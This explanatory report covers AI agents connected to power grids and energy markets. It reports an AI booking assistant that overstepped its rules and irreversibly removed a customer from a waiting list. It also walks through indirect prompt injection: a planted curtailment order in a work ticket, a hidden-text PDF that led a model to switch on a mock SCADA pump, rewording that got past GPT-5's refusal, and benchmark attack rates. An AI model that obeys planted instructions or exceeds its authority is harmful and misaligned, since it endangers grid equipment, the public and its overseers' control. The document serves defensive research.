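# Cybersecurity risks of connecting AI agents to power grid control and energy trading systems

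## How grids and power markets are run, and where AI agents connect

An electricity grid connects power plants to consumers through lines and transformers, and supply has to match demand from second to second. The people who keep that balance use software that collects readings from thousands of sites, works out which plants should run, and buys and sells the power. Since 2025 some grid operators have begun connecting AI agents to this software. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a task over several steps by calling tools, which are functions such as reading a meter, running a study of power flows or sending a command.

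AI agents raise a security concern because they can use tools. Someone who deceives an agent may cause errors in a machine or a market, rather than just a wrong answer as with a chatbot. How far those errors spread depends on which systems the agent can reach.

### One reading in, one command out

Operational technology (OT) means computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. On a grid, the central OT system is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which collects readings from remote equipment and sends commands back. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a US government reference work, describes the usual layout, in which a communications network connects a control server in a control centre to a remote terminal unit at each field site. The remote terminal unit is a small computer wired to the local sensors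 and switches.

Suppose a sensor in a substation measures 600 amperes on a high-voltage line. The remote terminal unit turns the measurement into a number and holds it until the control server next polls the site. The server polls at a fixed interval, and NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples. The reading then appears on an operator's screen, goes into an archive, and passes to the energy management system (EMS), the control-room software that estimates the grid's condition and helps operators run it.

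A single reading is weak evidence of the grid's state because sensors drift, messages go missing, and readings from different substations aren't taken at exactly the same moment. The EMS therefore performs state estimation, which uses the telemetry (the readings that equipment sends automatically) and a model of how the network is wired to find the voltages and flows that best fit all the readings. Later studies start from this estimate rather than the raw readings.

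The most important of those studies, contingency analysis, tests the N-1 rule, under which the grid must survive the loss of any one element. Suppose a second line runs parallel to the first, also carries 600 amperes, and each line can safely carry 1,000. If one line fails, most of its current shifts to the other, which could then carry close to 1,200. The operator therefore has to act while both readings still look normal. Contingency analysis finds such cases by removing each element from the model in turn and recalculating. *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) gives an example on a standard 118-node test network, in which the loss of one line pushes two others to 118% and 121% of their ratings and lowers the voltage at one node to 0.928 of its nominal value.

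The operator might respond by lowering the output of a plant that feeds the two lines. To do this, the operator enters a new set point (a target value), the server sends it to the site, and the local controller adjusts the plant. The next few polls show whether the flow has fallen. SCADA systems can also issue commands automatically, without an operator, when a reading leaves its permitted range.

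Protection relays operate outside this cycle. A relay monitors the current and voltage at one place and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if it detects a fault. It follows its own local programming, without instructions from the control centre. Relays therefore provide some protection against bad commands, but they protect equipment by disconnecting it, and the rest of the grid may need that equipment to stay connected. Somebody can also change a relay's settings.

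Security engineers sort all this equipment into layers with the Purdue model, a scheme that comes from manufacturing:

- Level 0 is the physical equipment with its sensors and actuators, such as breakers and transformers.
- Level 1 holds the devices that control it directly, including remote terminal units and relays.
- Level 2 holds supervisory software and operator screens.
- Level 3 holds the systems that support the operation as a whole, such as data archives and engineering servers.
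- Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks, with email, accounts, maintenance planning and often the trading desk.

Utilities differ on whether the EMS belongs at Level 2 or Level 3. The levels are meant to restrict which machines can communicate. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a Level 4 computer cannot reach Levels 2, 1 or 0 directly. Alternatively, a one-way gateway lets data out of the control network and nothing back in. The separation is rarely total. In one of NIST's example layouts, the corporate network has access to every control centre, and staff can reach field sites remotely for repairs. Agents make the separation harder to maintain, because much of their usefulness comes from combining information across levels, such as a maintenance email from Level 4 and live readings from Level 2 or 3.

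### How a market result becomes a command

Market results, rather than individual decisions by control-room operators, determine much of what a power plant does in a day. In much of the United States, non-profit bodies called independent system operators (ISOs) or regional transmission organizations run both the grid and its wholesale markets. FERC, the federal energy regulator, describes two linked energy markets. In the day-ahead market, plant owners and others offer to produce electricity in each hour of the next day, and the operator picks the cheapest mix that meets forecast demand, which creates a financial commitment. In the real-time market, the operator updates the plan every few minutes as equipment fails and demand and weather depart from the forecast. *Markets and Pricing* (Ferris, 2026) gives the interval as five minutes in New England, where the real-time market clears a much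 smaller volume than the day-ahead market.

A hypothetical example shows how the day-ahead and real-time markets fit together. A battery owner sells 10 megawatt-hours in the day-ahead market, for the hour from 6 p.m., at $80 each, earning $800. The battery turns out to hold less charge than the owner believed and delivers only 6 megawatt-hours. The owner must in effect buy the missing 4 at the real-time price. If that price is $200 per megawatt-hour, the shortfall costs $800, which cancels out the revenue from the sale. The wrong figure for the battery's charge caused this loss without any equipment failure or break-in.

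Power markets control physical equipment through the dispatch instruction, the message that tells each plant or battery how much to produce in the next interval. The market operator computes it with a program that takes in bids, demand forecasts, the estimated state of the grid and the list of equipment out of service, so a false bid or forecast can change a plant's or battery's output without anyone accessing SCADA. The program also computes the locational marginal price, the cost of supplying one more unit of electricity at a given point in the network. Separate markets pay for FERC's other two "building blocks": capacity, meaning readiness to produce at future peaks, and ancillary services, the fast-acting reserves that correct sudden changes.

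Small devices join these markets through aggregators. A distributed energy resource (DER) is a small generator, battery or controllable load on the local network, such as a home battery or a car charger. Each is too small to bid alone, so an aggregator signs up thousands, estimates what they can deliver together, and offers the total as if it were a single plant. When a dispatch instruction arrives, the aggregator's software divides it into a set point for each device and sends these out, commonly over the internet. Order No. 2222, a 2020 federal rule, requires market operators under federal jurisdiction to open their markets to such groups. FERC notes that state authorities oversee the Texas market operator, ERCOT, instead. This arrangement complicates security because one company's software controls many devices in homes and businesses, largely outside the layered networks that protect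 a substation.

### Agents, tools and the older kinds of AI

Researchers have studied AI on the grid for decades, according to the American Public Power Association's summary of a white paper by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation. Companies mostly use it for forecasting. A forecasting model takes numbers such as temperature and past demand and returns another number, always of the same kind. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) covers these models, along with machine-learning systems that give operators recommendations in real time.

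Learned controllers are a second type. They turn measurements directly into control actions, using a policy learned by trial and error, usually in simulation. PNNL, a US national laboratory, has one called HADREC for real-time emergency control. These controllers can act on equipment, but only through the inputs and actions their designers fixed in advance.

An agent built on a language model is much less constrained. It can take in an outage report, an operating manual and a table of voltages in the same session, and the model's output determines which tool runs next. In *A Roadmap Towards Agentic Intelligence in Power Systems*, a presentation to an ERCOT committee, Xie (2025) argues that because of this flexibility, a utility no longer needs a large clean dataset to train a model from scratch, and the agent can run the simulation programs that engineers already trust. Xie also lists susceptibility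 to adversarial attack and leaks of private data among the unsolved problems.

Connecting an agent to those programs used to require custom code for each pair. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, provides a common way to connect them. A small server sits in front of each program and lists its tools, giving each one's name, plain-language description and input format. The model reads this list and writes a structured request to use a tool. The server runs the function and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next step.

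*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes an MCP server placed in front of the open-source grid simulator of RTE, France's transmission operator. The server offers 34 tools, 16 of which inspect or change parts of a network model. Given a request to study the loss of one line, a planning agent breaks the job into loading the network, defining the outage, running the analysis and fetching the violations. The full output would exceed the amount of text a model can handle, so the server filters and aggregates it first, and the agent reasons only from the result. The agent completed such studies in preliminary tests on standard networks and on RTE's real-size grids, but quantitative benchmarks are still to come. Picault and Goubet present the server as a testbed and want the available tools to depend on the user's role, so that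 staff who operate the grid could not call functions meant for planners who redesign it.

### What is running in 2026

The most useful security fact about any deployment is whether the agent only reads data, makes recommendations to a person, or acts itself. Acting requires write access, which is permission to change equipment settings, send commands or submit bids.

The best-documented AI agent system in a grid operator's daily work is Genie, which Open Access Technology International (OATI) built for the California ISO. The ISO runs most of the state's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States. Owners of plants and lines send it requests before they take equipment out of service for maintenance. The industry calls these removals "outages", although customers normally lose no power. *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, by OATI senior vice president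 Khuhro, reports more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests a day, roughly 3,000 outages active at any time, and about 40 hours of analysts' work for each day of outages.

*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, is the ISO's own account of Genie from the prototype phase in 2025. It says staff check every entry in a request because the details feed reliability studies and market operations. It describes three jobs for Genie: detecting anomalies in new requests, extracting facts such as which transmission paths a request affects, and recommending next steps from written procedures and similar past events. Before answering a question, the system searches past requests, procedures and public price data and gives the relevant passages to the language model. Genie's suggestions "remain advisory", and operators make the final decision.

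Latitude Media reported that summer that ISO staff in the pilot were testing four agents one at a time. One scans requests and their free-form notes for operational keywords and flags discrepancies. Another compares new requests with historical ones, and a third compiles summaries each night. The models and agents run inside OATI's data centres, which already held the ISO's data. An OATI executive told the outlet that California would be the first state to actively manage outages with AI, although the system only reads and recommends.

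According to Khuhro, a panel at a 2026 IEEE power engineering conference in Montreal heard that Genie had since moved from pilot to production and was analyzing more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night. Some of its agents now start work in response to an event rather than a question, and one monitors critical outages continuously. Reviewers still make the final decisions. The public claim of production use comes through the vendor, though Gopinathan of the ISO presented the work on the panel. The published results cover speed but give no rate of missed problems or false alarms, which one would need to judge how much a reviewer should rely on the nightly report.

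Other organizations have agents at earlier stages. *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026), from the US power industry's research institute, EPRI, presents two. The first, aLLarMa, answers plain-English questions about grid alarms, and a 2026 update added basic suggested actions. EPRI describes it as an application for both real-time and offline data, but the public can try only a demonstration. EPRI also claims that its guardrails "eliminate hallucinations", but the presentation offers no test results to support this. The second, Raphson, creates a group of agents to carry out planning studies after an engineer approves the scope of work. Its protection agent can run short-circuit simulations, check how relays coordinate and update their settings. It does this in study software, but such settings are meant to be loaded into real relays eventually, so an error in the study could end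 up in those relays.

Research prototypes attempt more, but only in simulation. GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory, lets an engineer ask in conversation for the cheapest safe dispatch of a network or for its most dangerous single outage. Conventional solvers do the calculations, and the software checks that each solution has converged before the language model explains it. Jin and colleagues report a 100% success rate on the 118-node network with every language model they tried. In Argonne's *GridMind* feature, co-developer Kibaek Kim says it provides recommendations and "doesn't replace operators". PowerAgent, the Harvard project behind Xie's presentation, also keeps engineers in control while agents run tools such as PowerWorld, a commercial grid simulator. One demonstration covers how a new data centre would affect nearby lines and voltages.

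*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for overloaded lines, bad voltages and disconnected nodes, then plans a remedy. The plan can include opening or closing switches, placing and running batteries, and cutting demand. One agent writes the plan, another executes it on a sandboxed copy of the network, and a third analyzes the result and reverses the changes if they have not helped. The whole loop runs without a person. Zhang and colleagues call the system an exploration, not a production-ready product, and it operates only simulated switches. The remaining step to controlling real equipment is short, however, because the planner already produces structured commands that a different interface could send to that equipment.

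Most of these prototypes share a design that *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) states as a rule: the language model interprets the request and selects tools, a trusted solver computes every number, and a separate check determines what reaches the operator. The paper's agent for scheduling electric-car charging matched the solver's best answer, while a language model working alone left 7.5 to 9.5 times as much of the requested energy undelivered. On the harder task of repairing networks after an outage, the paper's agent fixed 17 of 39 cases and cut total violations by 52.3%. However, the language model still chooses which problem the solver receives, and accurate calculation does not correct old or false data. Alex Anderson of PNNL, who told the Montreal panel about agents that call power-flow solvers through MCP, warned that stale data could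 lead to invalid answers and potentially to cascading failures.

There is little public information about AI agents in DER dispatch and energy trading. The agents that Rojas and colleagues review for car charging, demand response and dispatch are research systems, and their own charging agent used a benchmark of recorded sessions. This evidence does not confirm that any language-model agent has authority to bid in a live market or command a fleet of batteries. Such agents could still exist without being publicly known, since trading firms and aggregators compete on their software and have little reason to describe it, whereas public grid operators have to explain what they do.

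Elsewhere, AI is mostly used for forecasting and planning, or is not yet in use. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and rank maintenance jobs. ERCOT is working with MIT on machine learning for studies of new grid connections (Walton, 2026, *Machine Learning Curves*). According to *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026), the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time, but these are still in development.

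Even the companies running these AI systems may not have a full account of them. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not trace an AI system's inputs, its actions and the reasons for them. New York is auditing how utilities use AI, and Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* covers the audit under a headline about risk in a "growing dependency".

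## What an agent adds to the attack surface

An attack surface is the set of places where an outsider can influence what a system reads, runs or has permission to do. The definition in NIST's online glossary also includes places where an attacker can extract data. For a SCADA server, the surface includes its network connections, its user accounts, the field devices that send it readings and the company that supplies its updates. Connecting an agent adds to this list and makes some of the existing items more dangerous.

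Free text is the clearest example. The notes field of an outage request could always mislead a person, but conventional software only stored and displayed it. An agent passes the note to its language model together with its operator's instructions, so the note can influence which tool runs next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C explains that current models enforce no boundary between instructions and data. They predict the next piece of text from everything that came before it, so a sentence in the note can work as a command. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material an agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its operator had given them. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) describes the attacker as someone who controls content, such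 as an email, a web page or a support ticket, but not code. The attack succeeds if the agent calls a tool with values the attacker chose. A false statement, such as a wrong date for the return of a line, can have the same effect without any hidden instruction.

Agents also connect systems that utilities used to keep separate. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, recommends combining the equipment records, outage history and weather data that utilities often hold in separate databases, because AI works better with all of it. Firewalls between the Purdue levels don't fully remove the risk this creates, because an email can influence the commands issued by an agent with approved connections to both email and a control system. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational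 Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners therefore prefer designs that push data out of the control network and give the AI no standing access back in, which works for an agent that only reads data.

An agent can also combine permissions that are normally kept separate. An outage planner, a control-room operator and a trader normally have separate logins, and each can do only one part of the work. An agent that does some of each job needs permissions from all three. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with counterparts in four other countries, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow inherits all of that access and can approve payments. Detection is delayed because the logs show a trusted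 account taking permitted actions. *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports the security firm Netwrix's findings that three-quarters of organizations do not fully oversee their AI tools' accounts and just over 40% let agents reach sensitive data and perform vital tasks. Those figures cover organizations in general, so utilities could be doing better or worse.

### The confused deputy

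A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its permissions. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper. *The Confused Deputy* tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler (a program that translates code) could write files in its own directory, where it recorded usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it.

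Hardy points out that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong later, when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. Hardy's remedy was a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could do so only if they already had one.

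*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused-deputy attack as one in which an agent accesses a resource for a user, and the agent has permission to access that resource but the user does not. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries, which are in a personnel database that the agent can open but the employee cannot. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) distinguishes confused-deputy attacks from tool abuse, in which an attacker uses an agent's legitimate tools for a harmful purpose without exploiting a gap in permissions.

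For an agent that reads documents, the condition needs to cover both the writer of the text and the action that follows from it, because the writer of a ticket or manual isn't the agent's user and may not have an account. David C cites a simple rule that does this: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop an agent from adjusting a power plant after reading a contractor's note, which may be the task the utility wants to automate. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests giving separate agents roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator". This helps only if the message between them is too restricted to carry instructions, for example a line number and two dates. A free-text summary could pass the attacker's instructions to the Actuator.

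### Read, recommend, write

How much harm a confused agent can do depends on its authority, which comes in three grades:

- **Read:** the agent retrieves and presents information, and a person decides what, if anything, to do with it.
- **Recommend:** the agent proposes a specific action, which takes effect only if a person approves it.
- **Write:** the agent's output takes effect without a further human decision.

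CISA similarly distinguishes passive systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's usual process for approving changes, from active ones, where trouble can escalate before operators notice. The grade of access does not measure how serious an action is. Texting customers about outages and controlling a transmission breaker both require write access, but Stewart and colleagues would let AI send the texts automatically and keep a person supervising any AI that controls a breaker. Read access is also risky because an agent can leak network diagrams and equipment inventories, which CISA counts among the data most valuable to attackers.

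Grading an agent's risk by its permissions alone can give the wrong result. Suppose an agent with read-only access summarizes 200 alarms for a control room and leaves out a warning that a relay on a heavily loaded line has failed. The omission may do little harm if operators still watch the full list, but if they have come to work from the summary, it has the same effect as recommending that nobody respond. CISA warns about this kind of dependency, in which operators miss safety information because the AI missed it. An attacker who wants to hide a problem may therefore need only to influence a summary.

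A load forecasting program can also affect the grid more than its permissions suggest. It may have no access to any plant, but if the dispatch software uses its forecasts automatically, it effectively has write access to the generation schedule. An attacker who lowers a forecast by 200 megawatts causes the software to schedule 200 megawatts too little, and reserves have to cover the gap. The attacker cannot use the forecast to open a chosen breaker, however, and limiting how far each forecast may depart from recent demand would restrict the damage.

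Human approval is hardest to classify because it depends on how people behave. A reviewer who receives 500 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each. If the first few thousand were sound, the reviewer may start approving later ones by habit. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) describes attackers who create these conditions so that a person rubber-stamps an action the agent has presented as urgent. The approval is then formally valid but contrary to what the organization intended. A system belongs in the recommend grade only if reviewers have time to refuse and evidence that did not come from the agent. Otherwise, it is safer to treat the system as having write access.

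### A fictional utility agent

Tarn Valley Electric, a hypothetical utility, runs an AI agent that reads outage tickets, equipment vendors' manuals, weather feeds and telemetry from solar parks. The agent also has write access that lets it submit bids to the wholesale market and curtail solar output, which means ordering a park to produce less than the sunlight allows.

On an ordinary day, the agent reads in a ticket that one of the two lines serving a solar park will be out of service tomorrow from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. The remaining line can carry 60 megawatts, and the agent estimates from the weather feed that the park could produce 90, so it offers the market 60 megawatts for those four hours. The next day it watches the telemetry and, as output approaches 60, sends lower set points to the park's inverters, the devices that convert the panels' current for the grid. It gets the range of settings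 they accept from the inverter manual.

If the ticket is false and both lines are in service, Tarn Valley gives up 30 megawatts for four hours, which costs $6,000 at $50 per megawatt-hour. The reverse error is more serious. Suppose somebody changes the date on a genuine ticket, so that the agent treats both lines as in service. It offers 90 megawatts and does not curtail, and the remaining line carries one and a half times its limit until an operator intervenes or a relay disconnects it. If the relay disconnects it, the grid loses all 90 megawatts at once. The control room might well catch the error first, because the EMS receives breaker positions directly rather than from the ticket.

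| Channel | Who can write to it | What checks it today | Action it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage tickets | Staff, contractors and owners of connected plants | The form checks dates and equipment names; a planner skims the notes | Curtailment and bids |
| Vendor manuals | The manufacturer and anyone who can upload to the document library | A malware scan; nobody reviews changes in wording | Curtailment, through inverter settings; bids, if the text contains instructions |
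| Weather feed | An outside forecasting company and its data suppliers | Range limits on the numbers; no check on written advisories | Bids, through expected output; curtailment, if an advisory contains instructions |
| Solar telemetry | Inverters, site computers, the monitoring vendor and anyone who gains access to them | Range limits and comparison with the previous reading | Curtailment and later bids |
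| Notes saved from earlier sessions | The agent, drawing on any other channel | None | Curtailment and bids |
| Staff requests | Control-room and trading staff | A login | Curtailment and bids |

Tarn Valley's checks catch honest mistakes, such as an impossible temperature or a misspelled line name, but they don't verify that a plausible entry is true or that its writer is authorized to trigger the resulting action.

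Purely numeric telemetry can mislead the agent but cannot carry a written instruction. Once text reaches the model, its intended purpose no longer limits which tool it can affect, so a sentence in an inverter manual could lead to a market bid. This is why *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent's attack surface as growing with the product of its parts instead of their sum. Tarn Valley has six channels and two actions, giving at most twelve routes, and a third action would add up to six more. An instruction the agent saves in its notes can also take effect in a later session.

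The combination is hypothetical, but Stewart and colleagues list commercial AI products for parts of it, namely outage management and bidding solar, wind and storage into markets.

### Attacks on agents, attacks with agents and malfunctions

An attack on an agent makes the victim's own agent misbehave, as when an outsider plants a false ticket at Tarn Valley. In an attack made with an agent, the attacker runs the agent, and the victim may not use AI at all. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that attackers now build AI models into their operations to automate reconnaissance and develop tools. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, treat attacks on agents and attacks made with them as separate fields of research, though a single incident can involve both, for instance if an attacker's agent writes the false tickets.

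An AI agent that exceeds its authority unprompted can do as much damage as one hijacked by an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to reserve gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

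At Tarn Valley, a malfunction and an attack on the agent could leave the same record, showing that a valid account sent a valid command to curtail 30 megawatts. To tell which had happened, investigators would need the tickets, readings and notes the agent had seen at that moment. The distinction also affects testing, because an agent's error rate in ordinary cases is a poor measure of its security. Even if the agent makes a harmful error in only one of every 10,000 ordinary cases, an attacker can search for the rare input that causes the error and use it repeatedly.

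### Whether these are ordinary software risks

A security engineer could reasonably object that little of this is new. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that AI systems "are fundamentally IT systems" and advise organizations to manage them within existing security frameworks. The confused deputy problem dates from shared mainframes. A conventional bidding program would also lose money on a false weather forecast. Giving a program only the permissions it needs protects against both old and new attacks.

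The objection is right about most of the remedies, but engineers can't repair prompt injection as fully as they can some older flaws. David C compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, which is why David C calls them "inherently confusable" and thinks a complete fix may never come. Training models to prioritize their operator's instructions, or marking outside text as data, makes attacks less likely to succeed. But an attacker can keep rewording the text, so these measures protect less than a complete fix would.

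*TwinGridShield* (2026), a proposal for checking grid agents' commands, raises a different problem. An agent may have permission to send a command that is unsafe in the grid's current condition. For example, curtailing 30 megawatts may be harmless at noon but dangerous on an evening when supply is short. Human operators and fixed programs already posed this problem, but it matters more with an agent because engineers can't list in advance every command it might produce.

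David C advises using conventional, predictable safeguards to limit what the system can do, and considering not using a language model where the remaining risk is unacceptable. Current official guidance is stricter. CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise confining agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Tarn Valley's agent can curtail a power plant without human approval, which is well outside that guidance.

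## Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

Indirect prompt injection exploits the lack of a boundary between instructions and data in the text a model receives. *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections*, by the pseudonymous security blogger veganmosfet, shows all the text that a simple agent sent to a small model. It began with standing instructions, then tool descriptions, then the user's question. When the model requested a tool, the agent software ran it, added the result to the end of the text and sent everything back to the model. In this model's format, the tool result even appeared under a marker that opens the user's turn.

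The markers are also text, so they cannot enforce the boundary. Xu and colleagues call this failure "instruction boundary collapse". Tool descriptions are part of the same text, so a tampered description can contain instructions too.

Developers can't simply stop tool results from affecting later tool calls, because agents need those results to choose their next step. For example, an agent that finds an overloaded line in one study should be able to run a second study to explain it.

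### A tampered work order

Suppose an attacker steals a contractor's login at Tarn Valley Electric, the fictional utility whose agent can submit bids and curtail solar parks. The attacker files a routine work order for cleaning panels at one park and adds an instruction to the notes for the agent to cut another park's output to zero.

1. A trader asks the agent to prepare tomorrow's bids. The agent software sends the model this request, the utility's standing instructions and the list of tools.
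2. The model requests the open work orders, and the software adds them to the text, notes included.
3. The model generates its next step from the longer text. Normally this would be a request for the line limits. If the injection succeeds, it is a request to curtail the other park.
4. The software checks that the request has the right format and that the agent's account may curtail parks. Both checks pass.
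5. The park's inverters receive a set point of zero. The agent goes on to prepare the bids and tells the trader they are ready.

If the park was producing 80 megawatts, Tarn Valley loses $4,000 an hour at a price of $50 per megawatt-hour, and the grid loses power that the dispatch software had scheduled.

A false work order about panel cleaning, with no hidden instruction, could not have curtailed a different park. But injection is less reliable than a false entry because the model follows the planted instruction only some of the time. The attacker also has to know or guess that an agent reads the notes and which tools it can call.

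### Two demonstrations on mock SCADA systems

*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, July 2025) demonstrated a prompt injection that reached an industrial tool. The test used an open-source MCP server that lets an AI application read and write values in WinCC, a SCADA product from Siemens. The application was Claude Desktop running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and a mock-up stood in for WinCC. The user asked for a summary of an emailed PDF that looked like a letter requesting a pay review. The PDF also contained an instruction to switch on a pump, written in white text on a white page and encoded so that it didn't read as plain English. The model summarized the letter and also called the write tool.

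The user in this scenario, tired of confirmation requests, had earlier clicked "always accept", so the application showed no further requests. The post's opening story about wrecked factory machines is only an illustration, since the mock-up controlled no real pump. The post reports one success without giving the number of attempts. It still shows that the attack can work with a widely available application and a server that has no bug to fix.

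The follow-up in November 2025 tested six models in a custom-built agent that could fetch web pages, read files and use four tools on a mock SCADA system. The write tool's description included the warning that it "directly controls real industrial equipment". The user asked the agent to fetch or summarize a web page containing invisible text, and the attack counted as successful if the agent then switched on a pump.

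All six models eventually followed the hidden instructions. One hidden text worked on all four open models, which ranged in size from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to MiniMax-M2 with 230 billion. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed a different text. GPT-5 took the most effort because it refused to write values without explicit permission until veganmosfet reworded the instruction. The agent had no permission checks, so the experiment tested only the models. Veganmosfet did not report success rates. All six models are now more than a year old.

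veganmosfet recommends taking the write tools out of the MCP server and also disabling writes in the SCADA system. That would have stopped every one of these attacks, at the cost of limiting the agent to reading.

### Attacks on a simulated control room

A real control room has several people who check each other, and an attacker may send more than one message. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested both conditions in a simulated nuclear plant. Five agents, all running the same model, played a senior reactor operator, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser. The attacker could pose as an insider, a vendor or an outside body such as a regulator, or send messages through a compromised assistant program. Each session allowed up to ten messages. After each one, the attacker received a short summary of its effects and could adapt the next.

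An attack counted as successful only if the plant lost one of six critical safety functions, which the simulator determined from the plant's state. Many benchmarks instead have another language model judge whether a response looks harmful, which is less reliable. Ordinary software graded each of the agents' actions by its type, the equipment involved and the plant's condition, and high-impact actions needed approval from a rule-based program standing in for a human.

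Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against each of four models. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a safety function in 8.7% of sessions, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-35B in 11.4% each, and Gemma 4 26B in 12.1%. Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, but none defeated all four. A panel of all four models, each with a veto, would therefore have blocked every attack in the set. Lee and colleagues treat this as a best case because a real attacker could adapt to the panel.

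Replayed attacks probably understate the risk. In a separate experiment that generated new attacks for each model, GPT-5.4-mini lost a safety function in 23.7% of sessions and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5%. Some of the difference from the replayed results may come from how the researchers selected the 149 sessions. But the two models also ranked in the opposite order, so a utility should be cautious about choosing a model based on one such score.

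The defences had equally uneven results. Turning on ten guardrails, including a two-person check and a rule that agents cite a procedure, cut the attack success rate by 6.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4-mini, but the rate rose by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, a change small enough to be chance. In normal plant conditions with the guardrails on, adding the safety adviser reduced the rate from 20.8% to 1.4% for GPT-5.4-mini, but the rate rose from 33.3% to 43.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many requests from supposed authorities that the GPT adviser vetoed, so a second agent is a weak check if the same message can deceive it too.

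These are small models in a text simulation, and each configuration ran with a single random seed. The attacks include open impersonation as well as instructions in documents, so the figures measure susceptibility to deception in general. Grid control rooms face similar deceptions, such as a forged vendor notice or an urgent request that seems to come from management.

### Success rates in 2026

The best large-scale evidence on injection comes from a public competition run by Gray Swan, an AI security testing company, with British and US government institutes and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and left no sign of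 it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

Gray Swan turned the successful attacks into a benchmark, and developers now report scores on it in system cards, which describe a new model's test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from September 2026, include these scores. Anthropic also reports results for Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks by trial and error. VentureBeat took figures for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, from that model's February 2026 system card.

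| Model and test | Success per attempt | At least one success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 attempts | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | – | 8.5% within 15 attempts | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | – | 27.0% within 15 attempts | OpenAI |
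| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5.1, stronger Shade attacker, coding | 56.9% | 38 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts | Anthropic |
| The same, with injection detectors on | 12.8% | 36 of 40 scenarios within 200 attempts | Anthropic |

The Anthropic and OpenAI scores on the Gray Swan benchmark are not strictly comparable because the attack sets differ slightly, and OpenAI tested a version with safeguards enabled while Anthropic left out its protections specific to prompt injection.

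If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For Claude Opus 5, a success rate of 0.4% per attempt would give 5.8% within 15 attempts, close to the measured 4.8%. For Claude Opus 4.6, 17.8% per attempt would give almost 100% within 200 attempts, but the measured figure is 78.6%, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. An attacker who can choose the task should therefore succeed more often than average.

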